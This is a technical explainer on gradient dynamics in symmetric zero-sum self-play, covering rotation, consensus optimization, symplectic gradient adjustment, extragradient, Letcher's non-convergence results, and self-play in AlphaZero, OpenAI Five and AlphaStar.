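uᵀ(S + A)u = uᵀSu

In continuous time the interaction turns u without changing its length, so all the damping has to come from S.

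At a Nash equilibrium θ*, no change of parameters improves the payoff against θ*. The payoff therefore cannot curve upwards there, so uᵀSu ≤ 0 for every u. If it curves downwards in every direction, training with small enough steps converges from nearby starting points. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* (2020) argues that almost all zero-sum games with continuous parameters have this downward curvature at their local equilibria, the points where no small change helps either player.

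That result has exceptions, including games that require mixing. If the equilibrium of a matrix game uses every action, every strategy earns zero against it, so the payoff against θ* is flat and S = 0. This is true however a network turns its weights into probabilities, so adding a softmax or more layers does not create damping. If the equilibrium uses only some of the actions, the payoff is flat in the directions that move probability among those actions.

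### Shared weights and separate copies

Two separate networks might seem more stable, or less, than one network with shared weights. Let u and w be their displacements from the same rest point. With equal learning rates and simultaneous updates, they change at the rates

du/dt = Su + Aw

dw/dt = Sw + Au

Adding the equations shows that u + w changes at the rate (S + A)(u + w), and subtracting them shows that u − w changes at the rate (S − A)(u − w). Since S is symmetric and A is antisymmetric, S − A is the transpose of S + A, so the two matrices have the same eigenvalues.

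The pair of networks therefore has the same eigenvalues as the single network, each occurring twice. Sharing weights keeps the two networks identical, which removes half of the possible displacements, but it does not by itself change local stability because the other half has the same stability. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), a study of preference learning, also considers only displacements that are equal for both players.

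A single sequence of weights can also represent both players in some games that are not fully symmetric. In a game from *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), the two players have different roles, but their gradients are equal whenever their policies are. So if both players start with the same policy and use the same gradient-based algorithm, their policies stay identical.

### A quarter turn in the plane

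The simplest rotating game has two parameters per player and the payoff f(x,y) = xᵀAy, where A turns a vector a quarter turn anticlockwise: Ay = (−y₂, y₁). Written out,

f(x,y) = x₂y₁ − x₁y₂

A player wins if it is less than half a turn ahead of its opponent around the origin. A player at the origin ties with every opponent, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues study this payoff in the disc game, where players must stay within a fixed distance of the origin.

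The self-play gradient is v(θ) = Aθ. It has the same length as θ and is perpendicular to it, so in continuous time the network circles the origin at a constant distance. A discrete step of size η = 0.1 moves the network along the tangent, which by Pythagoras' theorem multiplies its distance from the origin by √(1 + 0.1²), or about 1.005. A lap takes about 63 steps. After 1,000 steps, or nearly 16 laps, the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, about 145.

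If players must stay within distance 1 of the origin, the best response to θ is the point on the unit circle a quarter turn ahead of it. That response wins by the length of θ, so a network's distance from the origin equals its exploitability. A network that starts at 0.005, where it is almost unbeatable, reaches 0.72 after 1,000 steps, or about 16 laps around the origin. With a smaller step size of 0.01, the same 16 laps take 10,000 steps and multiply the distance by only 1.65.

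Rock-paper-scissors is a disc game played on three evenly spaced points on a circle. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that essentially any symmetric zero-sum payoff is a sum of disc games in suitable coordinates, either exactly or to any desired accuracy. Even a transitive game, where the payoff is a difference in ratings, has this form. If each player x has coordinates (1, r(x)), the disc-game formula becomes r(x)·1 − 1·r(y). Because the first coordinate is fixed at 1, the player can't rotate and can only increase its rating.

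### Any smooth dynamics can occur

Because f is antisymmetric, one might hope that self-play rules out the worst kinds of behaviour. It rules out none of them. Take any smooth vector field v and define

f(x,y) = ½(x − y)·(v(x) + v(y))

Exchanging x and y flips the sign of the first factor and leaves the second unchanged, so this is a valid symmetric zero-sum game. Its gradient with respect to x is

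½(v(x) + v(y)) + ½Dv(x)ᵀ(x − y)

where Dv is the Jacobian of v. At x = y = θ the second term vanishes and the first equals v(θ). The field chosen at the start is therefore the self-play gradient of this game.

In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) point out that gradient learning in games that are not zero-sum can produce the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a permanent cycle, and the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. These need two and three players, respectively. The formula above produces both from one network playing itself, with two weights for the oscillator and three for the Lorenz system. A proof that self-play converges must therefore assume something more about the game, such as enough curvature. Anagnostides and colleagues later proved that even finding a symmetric first-order equilibrium can be computationally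 hard.

A network can also move steadily in one direction without improving. Let each player have a single parameter, with payoff

f(x,y) = sin(x − y)

The gradient with respect to x is cos(x − y), which is 1 whenever x = y, so training increases θ at a constant rate forever. With steps of 0.1, the network beats the version it started from for the first 31 steps, loses to it from step 32 to step 62, and then starts beating it again. Throughout training, an opponent a quarter turn ahead (θ + π/2) wins by 1, the largest possible payoff.

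This is the disc game played on the rim, with θ as the angle. Here both S and A are zero, so the Jacobian does not reveal the cycle. The self-play gradient is the gradient of θ itself, which rises throughout training like a rating. But the payoff between two players is not the difference in these apparent ratings, so a steady gradient and regular wins over recent checkpoints are weak evidence of progress. The equilibrium is again a mixture, in which a player chooses at random between two opposite angles and earns zero on average against every opponent.

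### Stable points and Nash equilibria

Even when training settles, it may stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues equated local Nash equilibria with rest points around which the symmetric part of the Jacobian has the right sign. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), the longer journal version, dropped this claim and gave counterexamples showing that a point can be stable without being a local Nash equilibrium, and vice versa.

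In zero-sum games, Mazumdar and colleagues proved that equilibria with strict curvature always attract gradient learners, but that other points can attract them too. Their example has one parameter per player. A version for shared weights adds a rating to three copies of the disc game:

f(x,y) = r(x) − r(y) + 3(x₂y₁ − x₁y₂), where r(x) = ½(x₂² − 3x₁²)

The origin is not an equilibrium, because moving the second weight away from zero raises the rating. A player at (0, 1) beats the origin by ½, and if the weights must lie between −1 and 1, the exploitability of the origin is ½. Self-play still converges to the origin from any nearby start, for any step size below ⅓. The Jacobian there has rows (−3, −3) and (3, 1), and its eigenvalues, −1 ± 2.24i, both have negative real parts.

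Suppose the second weight rises slightly, to t. The rating pushes it up further at rate t, but the interaction pushes the first weight down at rate 3t. Once the first weight is negative, the interaction pulls the second weight back at a rate three times the first weight's size. The winning move disappears because the opponent is a copy that changes along with the player.

Letcher and colleagues consider stability the better goal in cases like this, because a player who deviates gains at first but is worse off after the other player adapts. Mazumdar and colleagues regard such points as artifacts of the learning algorithm. The second view is more convincing for a network that will face new opponents, because the network no longer adapts after training, so an opponent can play (0, 1) and win ½ in every game. Ordinary training also doesn't reliably prefer real equilibria when they exist. A toy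 game in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (2019) has three local equilibria and one rest point that is not an equilibrium, and simultaneous gradient descent can converge to any of the four.

Separate networks can learn at different speeds, so they can escape some points that would attract a shared network. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) analyses how unequal learning rates change which points are stable when each player has one parameter. In the two-weight example above, the origin stops attracting the players if one network learns more than three times as fast as the other. The equality between shared and separate weights therefore depends on equal learning rates.

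Training can also leave a true equilibrium. The quarter-turn game is one case, though there the network moves outwards only because its steps are finite. The following game, with one parameter between −1 and 1, has the same problem even in continuous time:

f(x,y) = x³y − xy³

The payoff against 0 is always zero, so 0 is a Nash equilibrium. The self-play gradient is 3θ³ − θ³ = 2θ³, which points away from 0 on both sides. A network that starts slightly above 0 moves away slowly, then faster, until it reaches the limit at 1, where an opponent at −0.58 beats it by 0.385. A developer who tested the trained network only against slightly different versions of itself would find nothing wrong, because every opponent between 0 and 1 loses to it.

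## 2017 to 2020: consensus optimization, symplectic gradient adjustment and extragradient

Researchers traced the cycling to rotation and also looked for updates that would stop it. Near an equilibrium that requires mixing, following the plain self-play gradient v does not converge at any learning rate, so a correction has to change the direction of the update.

### Consensus optimization

Mescheder and colleagues started from the fact that v is zero at every rest point. A developer could therefore minimize L(θ) = ½‖v(θ)‖² by ordinary gradient descent, which cannot cycle. They found that this worked badly on its own, and it can end at an unstable rest point or at a local minimum of L where v is not zero. Their algorithm, consensus optimization, follows v and subtracts only a multiple λ of the gradient of L. That gradient is Jᵀv, where J = S + A is the Jacobian of v, made up of the curvature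 S and the interaction A. The update is therefore

θ ← θ + η(v − λJᵀv)

Each step computes v, differentiates half its squared length with respect to the weights, and subtracts the result. Since v is itself computed by a backward pass, the second differentiation runs back through that pass. Standard deep-learning software supports this as double backpropagation.

Near a rest point, half the squared length of a small displacement u now changes at the rate

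uᵀSu − λ‖Ju‖²

At a Nash equilibrium the first term is never positive, and the second is negative for every u if J is invertible. Training therefore converges from nearby starting points for any positive λ if the learning rate is small enough. Mescheder and colleagues proved this for two players in a zero-sum game, and the same calculation applies to a shared network.

Shared weights do make one coding mistake easy. Plain self-play has to hold the opponent's copy fixed, but the gradient of L has to include both copies. The player's own copy contributes Sv and the opponent's copy contributes −Av. If the opponent's copy stays fixed in the second differentiation, the update becomes v − λSv. This has no term that counters the rotation, so near a mixed equilibrium it is the same as plain gradient ascent.

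### Symplectic gradient adjustment

The correction in consensus optimization equals λ(A − S)v. Only A produces rotation, so Balduzzi and colleagues kept that part and dropped the other:

θ ← θ + η(v + λAv)

They called the method symplectic gradient adjustment, after the geometry of classical mechanics. Letcher and colleagues note that Gemp and Mahadevan independently discovered the same update and named it "crossing-the-curl".

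In a pure rotation, the gradient v is a quarter turn away from the displacement from equilibrium. Multiplying by A again adds another quarter turn, so Av points back at the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors at x = (½, ¼, ¼), for example, v = (0, ¼, −¼) and Av = (−½, ¼, ¼). The vector from x to the equilibrium is (−⅙, 1/12, 1/12), which is one third of Av.

Because A describes the opponent's effect on a player's gradient, Av is the change in the gradient when the opponent's copy moves along v. To first order,

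v + λAv = ∇₁f(θ, θ + λv)

The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient against an opponent who has already taken a step of size λ. In the example with λ = 1, the opponent has moved from (½, ¼, ¼) to (½, ½, 0). Against that opponent, rock earns −½, paper ½ and scissors 0. The update therefore moves probability from rock to paper, whereas the plain gradient moves it from scissors to paper.

For players with separate weights, the algorithm computes the adjustment from two products of the Jacobian with a vector, which takes about two extra backward passes. With a shared network, a developer can instead shift the frozen copy by λv and compute an ordinary gradient against it. This requires two gradients per step and no second derivatives.

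Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the adjustment may lead a player to act against its own interest, which they accept if it helps training converge. In symmetric self-play, this problem disappears to first order. Because A is antisymmetric, v·Av = 0, so the adjusted update improves the player's payoff against the current opponent at the same rate as the plain gradient.

Letcher and colleagues proved that the method converges locally to a rest point if S has no positive eigenvalue there, J is invertible, the learning rate is small enough, and λ lies between 0 and 4/κ, where κ is the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S. At an equilibrium where S = 0, κ is also 0 and any positive λ works. They also showed that, when λ and the learning rate are small, training from a random start almost never converges to a rest point that repels plain gradient steps in some direction.

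The theorems for both corrections require J to be invertible, but in neural networks many changes to the weights leave the policy the same. Moving the weights in such a direction has no effect on v, so J is not invertible. This redundancy may be harmless, since the network's play doesn't change, but the theorems don't cover it.

### Extragradient and optimistic gradient

An older method needs no second derivatives. In 1976 G. M. Korpelevich proposed the extragradient method for finding saddle points. In self-play, a developer first estimates v(θ) and takes a trial step to θ + λv(θ). Two copies of the trial network then play each other, and their games give a second gradient. Finally, the developer goes back to θ and applies that second gradient:

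θ ← θ + ηv(θ + λv(θ))

The trial step usually has the same size as the real one, so λ = η. Each update needs two gradients and, in reinforcement learning, two batches of games.

Optimistic gradient saves the second batch by reusing the gradient from the previous step:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η(2v(θₖ) − v(θₖ₋₁))

Optimistic gradient descent adds the latest change in the gradient to the current gradient, on the assumption that the next change will be the same. It computes one gradient per step and stores the previous one. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues applied a version to GANs in 2018.

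Near a rest point, the extragradient direction changes half the squared length of a displacement u at the rate

uᵀSu + λ(‖Su‖² − ‖Au‖²)

The rotation now shrinks the displacement through the term −λ‖Au‖². The term λ‖Su‖² increases the displacement, but at a Nash equilibrium uᵀSu outweighs it if λ is small compared with the inverse of the largest curvature.

Kim and Bailey describe extragradient and optimistic gradient as the two best-known methods whose last iterate is guaranteed to converge in the zero-sum matrix games they study. For extragradient, they cite a convergence rate of 1/√T for the last iterate after T steps, compared with 1/T for the average of the iterates. Researchers later adapted extragradient to language models trained on human preferences.

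### The updates side by side

To first order, each of these corrections evaluates the gradient after moving one or both copies of the network along v. In the table, λ is the size of that move. The last column gives the factor by which one step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance to equilibrium in the quarter-turn game, f(x,y) = x₂y₁ − x₁y₂.

| Method | First-order update | Player's own copy | Opponent's copy | Factor per step |
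|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | v | stays | stays | 1.005 |
| Symplectic, λ = 1 | v + λAv | stays | moves ahead | 0.906 |
| Consensus, λ = 1 | v + λ(A − S)v | moves back | moves ahead | 0.906 |
| Extragradient, λ = 0.1 | v + λ(A + S)v | moves ahead | moves ahead | 0.995 |
| Optimistic gradient | v + η(A + S)v | moves ahead | moves ahead | 0.995 |

The factors are easy to check. In this game v = Aθ, and two quarter turns reverse a vector, so Av = −θ. A symplectic step with λ = 1 therefore gives

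θ + 0.1(Aθ − θ) = 0.9θ + 0.1Aθ

The two terms are perpendicular, so the new distance is √(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.906 times the old one. Extragradient with a trial step of 0.1 gives 0.99θ + 0.1Aθ, so the distance is multiplied by √(0.99² + 0.1²) = 0.995. Consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment halve the distance in 7 steps, while extragradient takes 139.

This gap comes only from the choice of λ. Because S = 0 in the quarter-turn game, the three corrections are identical when they use the same λ, and extragradient with a trial step of 1 would also multiply the distance by 0.906.

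A large λ is not always better. If the game rotates at speed b, the pull towards equilibrium is λb², and symplectic steps converge only when

η < 2λ/(1 + λ²b²)

For b = 10 and λ = 1, the learning rate must stay below 0.02, but with λ = 0.1 it can be almost 0.1. A sensible λ is therefore about 1/b, where b is the speed of the fastest rotation in the game. Slower rotations are then pulled toward the equilibrium much more weakly.

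Slow rotations also explain why extragradient has a guarantee of only 1/√T even though it can shrink the distance to the equilibrium by a constant factor per step. At speed b, with λ = η, the distance after T steps is roughly exp(−η²b²T/2) times the starting distance. If opponents must stay within distance 1 of the origin, the exploitability is b times the distance. For a given T, it is highest at b = 1/(η√T), because faster games have converged further by then and opponents have less to gain in slower ones. At that speed, a network that started at distance 1 still has exploitability of about 0.61/(η√T) after T steps.

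*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) collects the formulas for these and several related algorithms, including competitive gradient descent, in which both players solve a simplified version of the game at each step. In zero-sum games, competitive gradient descent agrees with symplectic gradient adjustment to first order, so it belongs in the same row of the table.

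### Rest points that the corrections should avoid

The sign of S in these updates matters most when training is near a bad rest point. In a transitive game, where the payoff is a difference in ratings r, A is zero and plain ascent climbs the rating. If r(θ) = θ², the worst possible player is at θ = 0, and plain ascent moves away from it. The consensus update is

v − λSv = 2θ − 4λθ = 2θ(1 − 2λ)

For λ above ½ the sign flips and training converges to the worst player. Balduzzi and colleagues gave an example of this kind to argue that consensus optimization cannot be a general method. Symplectic adjustment has no effect here because A = 0. Extragradient leaves the bad point faster than plain ascent.

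Consensus optimization can also stop at a point that is not a rest point of self-play. Let r(θ) = e^θ, so a higher θ is always better. With λ = 1 the update is e^θ − e^(2θ), which is positive below θ = 0 and negative above it, so training settles at 0 from either side. The self-play gradient there is still 1, and a player at θ = 1 would beat one at θ = 0 by 1.72. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their method can create such spurious points of attraction. The remedy is a small λ, which here moves the stopping point up to θ = ln(1/λ) but also weakens the damping.

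Symplectic adjustment has a similar weakness when rotation is strong and the push away from a bad point is weak. Add a small rating, ½ε‖x‖², to the quarter-turn game. The origin is now the worst-rated player, and plain training spirals away from it. The adjusted update is

(ε − λ)θ + (1 + ελ)Aθ

If λ is greater than ε, the first term points inwards, and training with small steps converges to the origin. Extragradient with λ = η also converges to the origin once the learning rate exceeds about 2ε.

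Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the sign of λ with two tests. The first computes vᵀSv, which is negative if the payoff curves downwards along the gradient, as it does near a stable point. The second checks whether a move along Av would shorten the gradient v, and so lead towards a rest point. If Av leads towards the point, λ is +1 when the point looks stable and −1 when it looks unstable, so that the adjustment pushes training away from an unstable point. If Av leads away from the point, the two signs are reversed.

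Their code multiplies the two test results, divides by the number of parameters, adds 0.1 and takes the sign. The 0.1 makes λ positive when the result is close to zero. This is needed at mixed equilibria, where S = 0 makes the first test exactly zero. But both tests shrink to zero near every rest point, so the 0.1 makes the sign positive there too. In the game above with ε = 0.01, the sign is +1 whenever the network is within about 2.1 of the origin, and training still converges to the worst-rated player. The rule can steer training away from a bad region at a distance, but not when the network is already close.

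### The experiments

The original tests used GANs and very small games. Mescheder and colleagues tested consensus optimization on the same eight-cluster data on which plain training had never settled. Both networks had four hidden layers of 16 units. With λ = 10 and the same learning rate of 0.0001, the generator converged smoothly to all eight clusters. The eigenvalues of the corrected field also moved away from the imaginary axis, as the theory predicts.

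Mescheder and colleagues then trained image generators on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of objects and animals, and on CelebA, which contains celebrity faces. They left out batch normalization, a rescaling of each layer's signals that such networks usually needed to train at all. On CIFAR-10 with three convolutional layers, consensus optimization learned about as fast as alternating gradient steps with batch normalization, and its final images scored slightly better on a standard automatic measure. The gap was larger with four layers. The two networks' losses stayed almost constant throughout, which the local theory doesn't explain. They also reported that the method became less stable in deeper networks, probably because gradients in different layers have very different sizes.

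Balduzzi and colleagues first tested a game with weak attraction and strong rotation, where a = 1 and b = 10 in the eigenvalue −a + ib. Plain gradient steps converge only for learning rates below 2/101 (about 0.02). As expected, plain steps converged very slowly at 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged fast at 0.1. Symplectic adjustment converged quickly at 0.01 and 0.032 and began to overshoot only at 0.1.

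In a second test, on a purely rotating game, they compared symplectic gradient adjustment with optimistic gradient at learning rates from 0.01 to 1.75, stopping each run after 250 steps. Optimistic gradient was faster at its best setting but failed at rates outside 0.3 to 1.2, while symplectic gradient adjustment worked over a wider range. Optimistic gradient probably failed at low rates because of the 250-step limit, since in such a game it converges at every sufficiently small rate, but slowly.

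Their GAN experiment used 16 clusters in a four-by-four grid and networks with six layers of 384 units. Plain training produced only some of the clusters and later hopped between them. Symplectic adjustment converged to the full grid within 8,000 steps, and the sign rule made it slightly faster. Consensus optimization did about as well. The learning rates came from a grid search judged by inspecting the results at step 8,000, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the methods behave without tuning.

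Letcher and colleagues added a test with a single 75-dimensional cluster, where the generator cannot skip clusters but can still get the shape wrong. A plain GAN matched the spread of the data in only one direction. With symplectic gradient adjustment, it approximately matched the spread in all 75 directions.

These results show that the corrections can stop rotation in networks with thousands of weights or more. But they are only indirect evidence about a network that plays itself, because a generator and a discriminator have different jobs and different weights, and the GAN experiments evaluated the generator's output without measuring exploitability.

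### Noisy gradients in reinforcement learning

Developers can differentiate a GAN's payoff directly, but in most games they have to estimate v from the results of sampled games. Estimating the corrections requires more from those samples than estimating the plain gradient does.

R is again the first seat's result, and g₁ and g₂ are the directions that make each seat's moves more likely. The simplest estimate of v is R·g₁, and the simplest estimate of A is R·g₁g₂ᵀ. Each g is a sum over all the moves that seat made. In a game with T moves per side, the typical squared length of g grows in proportion to T, so the variance grows as T for the estimate of v and as T² for the estimate of A. Going from 1 move to 100 therefore multiplies the variance by 100 for v and by 10,000 for A. Better estimators can reduce both variances, but second-order estimates start with a much higher one.

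Consensus optimization has another bias. Noise makes the squared length of an estimated gradient larger on average than that of the true gradient, so the method also penalizes noise. In rock-paper-scissors with a softmax policy, the variance of R·g₁ from a single game is 4/9 at the equilibrium and zero for "always rock", so this penalty favours the most exploitable strategies. Mescheder and colleagues note that the bias is inversely proportional to the batch size and that a developer can subtract an estimate of it.

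Shifting the opponent's copy, or both copies, avoids estimating A. Noise still limits how close training can get to the equilibrium. Suppose that in the quarter-turn game every gradient estimate has an independent random error of typical length σ. Each extragradient step then shrinks the squared distance to equilibrium by a fixed fraction and adds new noise. The two balance at a squared distance of

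ησ²(1 + λ²)/(2λ − η − ηλ²)

With the usual choice λ = η, this is close to σ² for every small learning rate. Smaller steps add less noise, but the shorter trial step weakens the pull by just as much. Keeping λ = 1 instead gives a typical distance of 0.33σ at η = 0.1 and 0.10σ at η = 0.01. So in a noisy game, the trial step should be much longer than the real one. Larger batches help in either case because they reduce σ.

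### Games in which every correction fails

The guarantees so far are local. They apply only when training starts near a suitable rest point, so they don't cover games without one. In the game f(x,y) = sin(x − y), for example, S and A are both zero, so all four corrections reduce to the plain gradient and the network still goes round the circle forever.

The corrections do not remove false equilibria either. If a rest point attracts plain training but is not a Nash equilibrium, it still attracts training with any of the four corrections when λ and the learning rate are small. One such point is the origin in the two-weight example of a rating plus three disc games. Symplectic gradient adjustment converges to it even with λ = 1.

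Letcher asked whether some better algorithm could converge from every starting point. He called an algorithm reasonable if it stops only where every player's gradient is zero and almost never converges to a strict maximum, a point where all players could reduce their losses by moving in any direction. He then constructed a smooth two-player game in which each player's loss grows without limit as the parameters grow, a property that would guarantee a minimum if there were a single loss function. The only point with zero gradients in this game is a strict maximum, so every reasonable algorithm either diverges or keeps moving forever, whether or not it uses gradients.

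Adding a good rest point to the game does not guarantee convergence. Letcher showed that the region from which training reaches that point can be arbitrarily small, so a reasonable algorithm with random starting weights can fail with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

The players' losses in that game do not sum to zero, so he built a second, zero-sum example and proved that plain gradient steps, the four corrections and several other methods all cycle in it at small learning rates. Each player there has one parameter. A single network with two weights follows exactly the same path in the symmetric game

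f(x,y) = r(x) − r(y) + x₂y₁ − x₁y₂, where r(θ) = ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) − ¼(θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴)

The rating has its four peaks at (±1, ±1), and the other two terms are the quarter-turn game. In continuous time, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate θ₁² + θ₂² − θ₁⁴ − θ₂⁴. This rate is positive at distances below 1, except at the origin, and negative at distances above √2, so training ends up in the ring between them. Inside the ring, the network always circles the origin in the same direction, at half a radian per unit of time or faster, so it never settles.

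Letcher's proofs for the plain gradient and the four corrections also apply to this network, because those updates depend only on v and its Jacobian. Stronger corrections make the outcome worse. Consensus optimization with λ above ½ and small steps converges to the origin, where the network loses by ½ to a player at (1, 1).

The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability. Against this mixture, the rotating terms average to zero and an opponent playing x earns r(x) − ½, which is never positive because r peaks at ½. A developer could represent this equilibrium with two stored networks, but each of the algorithms above returns a single set of weights, and no single set of weights is an equilibrium in this game.

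Letcher also proved that in these games, a reasonable algorithm whose parameters stay bounded has no continuous measure of progress. This measure would be a quantity with a lower limit that falls at every step until training stops, as the loss does in ordinary training. Developers therefore cannot use one general-purpose training curve to certify convergence in every game. Letcher left open whether such cycles occur in large networks. The counterexamples have two parameters, and good rest points in larger games may attract training from most starting weights.

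## 2016 to 2024: large-scale self-play in board and video games

Letcher left open whether large networks cycle in practice. The best-known game-playing programs provide some evidence, because their developers trained them with ordinary gradients, without extragradient steps or any of the other corrections. To keep training stable, the developers relied on tree search or a careful choice of opponents.

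### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), experts had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only by playing itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), under the name AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

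AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a vector p of move probabilities and an estimate v of the final result. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations. For both sides, the search favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The share of the search that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z (−1, 0 or 1), gradient descent reduces

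(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict the game's result, the second trains it to choose the moves the search chose, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network then plays both sides of the next games.

After 700,000 training steps, AlphaZero played 100-game matches against the strongest programs available. It beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

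These games suit self-play better than rock-paper-scissors does. Both players see the whole board, so every position has a definite value under best play, and in principle one could compute that value by working backwards from the end of the game. A perfect player never needs to randomize, and a single network could represent such a player.

The search also changes what the network learns. Suppose a move sets a trap that works only because the opponent's copy usually replies badly. A plain policy gradient would make the trap more likely, and later the better reply, and so on. A tree search can find the better reply before the move is played, in which case π gives the trap a low probability. With unlimited search, π would contain only the best moves regardless of the network's current policy, so the network would learn to imitate fixed targets and its strategy would not cycle. A real search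 covers a tiny fraction of the possible games and follows the network's own estimates, so it is least reliable at preventing cycles where those estimates are badly wrong.

Strength in these games is also mostly transitive among ordinary players. AlphaGo Zero relied on this by replacing its best version only when a new one won at least 55% of games against it. In rock-paper-scissors, new versions could pass that test forever without improving overall. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest weights, and its rating still rose throughout training.

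A small comparison in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, supports the same conclusion. Zhong and colleagues found that an agent trained against its latest copy won about 54% of its games against one trained on random past versions. Older opponents seem to help little when the newest one is also the best.

### Older opponents in robot sumo and Dota 2

Training against older versions of an opponent helped more in physical contests. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated robots to wrestle, race and take penalty kicks. When two separate agents each trained against the other's latest version, one often became much stronger early on and the other never recovered. Long runs also produced agents that beat their usual opponent but did badly against agents from other runs.

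Bansal and colleagues therefore drew each opponent at random from past versions of the agent. They tested this method in sumo, where a robot wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. The game is not quite zero-sum, because a draw counts as a loss for both. They trained four agents, each with a different limit on how old an opponent could be, and then had the agents play one another. The table shows each agent's average win rate against the other three.

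| Opponents during training | Humanoid robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent 20% of training | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both robots, but the best alternative differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained four-legged robot is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over. In a different simulated sumo game, however, Zhong and colleagues found no clear difference between training against the latest opponent and training against random past ones.

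A better win rate against three related agents is weak evidence of how well an agent would do against the opponent best able to beat it. Adam Gleave and colleagues later successfully trained adversaries to beat the humanoids from Bansal's project.

OpenAI used the same idea on a much larger scale for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Unlike Go, it is a game of imperfect information, because players see only the parts of the map near their own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a network of about 159 million parameters trained for ten months. Copies of the network controlled all ten heroes. It played its latest version in 80% of games and past versions in the other 20%. Including past versions was meant to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent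 forgets how to beat a wide range of opponents because a narrow set of tricks is enough to beat its immediate predecessor.

The system chose useful past versions automatically. Each past version i has a score qᵢ, and its probability pᵢ of being the next past opponent is proportional to exp(qᵢ). Whenever the current network beats version i, the score falls:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η/(N·pᵢ)

Here N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. If the current network loses, the score stays the same. Versions chosen more often have a larger pᵢ, so their scores fall less with each defeat. This offsets their more frequent games, and on average each score falls in proportion to the current network's win rate against that version. Versions that can still win therefore remain likely opponents, however old they are.

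In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the humans abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, some more than once, for a total of 42 wins.

How much the older opponents contributed is unclear, because Berner and colleagues set many details of the system without full ablations (tests that remove one component at a time). Tencent's JueWu, which plays the similar game Honor of Kings, trained by plain self-play against its own current version, according to the survey *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

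### AlphaStar's league

Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, in *Nature* in 2019. StarCraft players also cannot see most of the map, and the game's strategies beat one another in a cycle. An early attack beats a player who invests everything in the economy, a solid defence beats the early attack, and the investor outgrows the defender.

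AlphaStar's networks first imitated human games and then trained in a league of current agents and frozen past versions. The league had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to deploy. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past versions from the whole league, with more games against those they found hard to beat. The remaining 15% went to old opponents that they had forgotten how to beat and to past exploiters.
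- Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents and did not need to play well against anyone else.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole league.

Training periodically reset the exploiters to the weights learned from human games, which kept them from all converging on the same attack. The exploiters in effect estimated how exploitable the main agents were during training, and each successful attack became new training data.

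AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In ablations, leagues without exploiters produced weaker agents that were easier to exploit. Agents trained by plain self-play also earned a high rating, but they were more likely to lose to their own earlier versions, a weakness that a rating based on average results would not show.

The league trains several networks at once, rather than one network against itself. The exploiters use computing power but are not useful as finished players.

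### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, also from 2019, Balduzzi and colleagues explained when such a population is necessary. Let Pᵢⱼ be the payoff of player i against player j, in a group of n players, and let rᵢ be player i's average payoff over the whole group. Then

Pᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + Cᵢⱼ

The difference in brackets is the transitive part, in which rᵢ acts as a rating. The remainder, C, is the cyclic part. Each row of C sums to zero, so a player's total advantage over some opponents in C equals its total disadvantage against the others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the same split exists for continuous families of networks, with integrals in place of the averages.

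For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action, a dud that loses to the other three. Rock ties with itself, loses to paper, and beats scissors and the dud, so its average payoff is ¼. Paper and scissors also average ¼, and the dud averages −¾. The ratings predict a payoff of ¼ − (−¾) = 1 for rock against the dud, which is correct, and 0 for rock against paper. The cyclic part is therefore rock-paper-scissors with a row and column of zeros for the dud. In this game, self-play makes lasting progress only on the transitive part.

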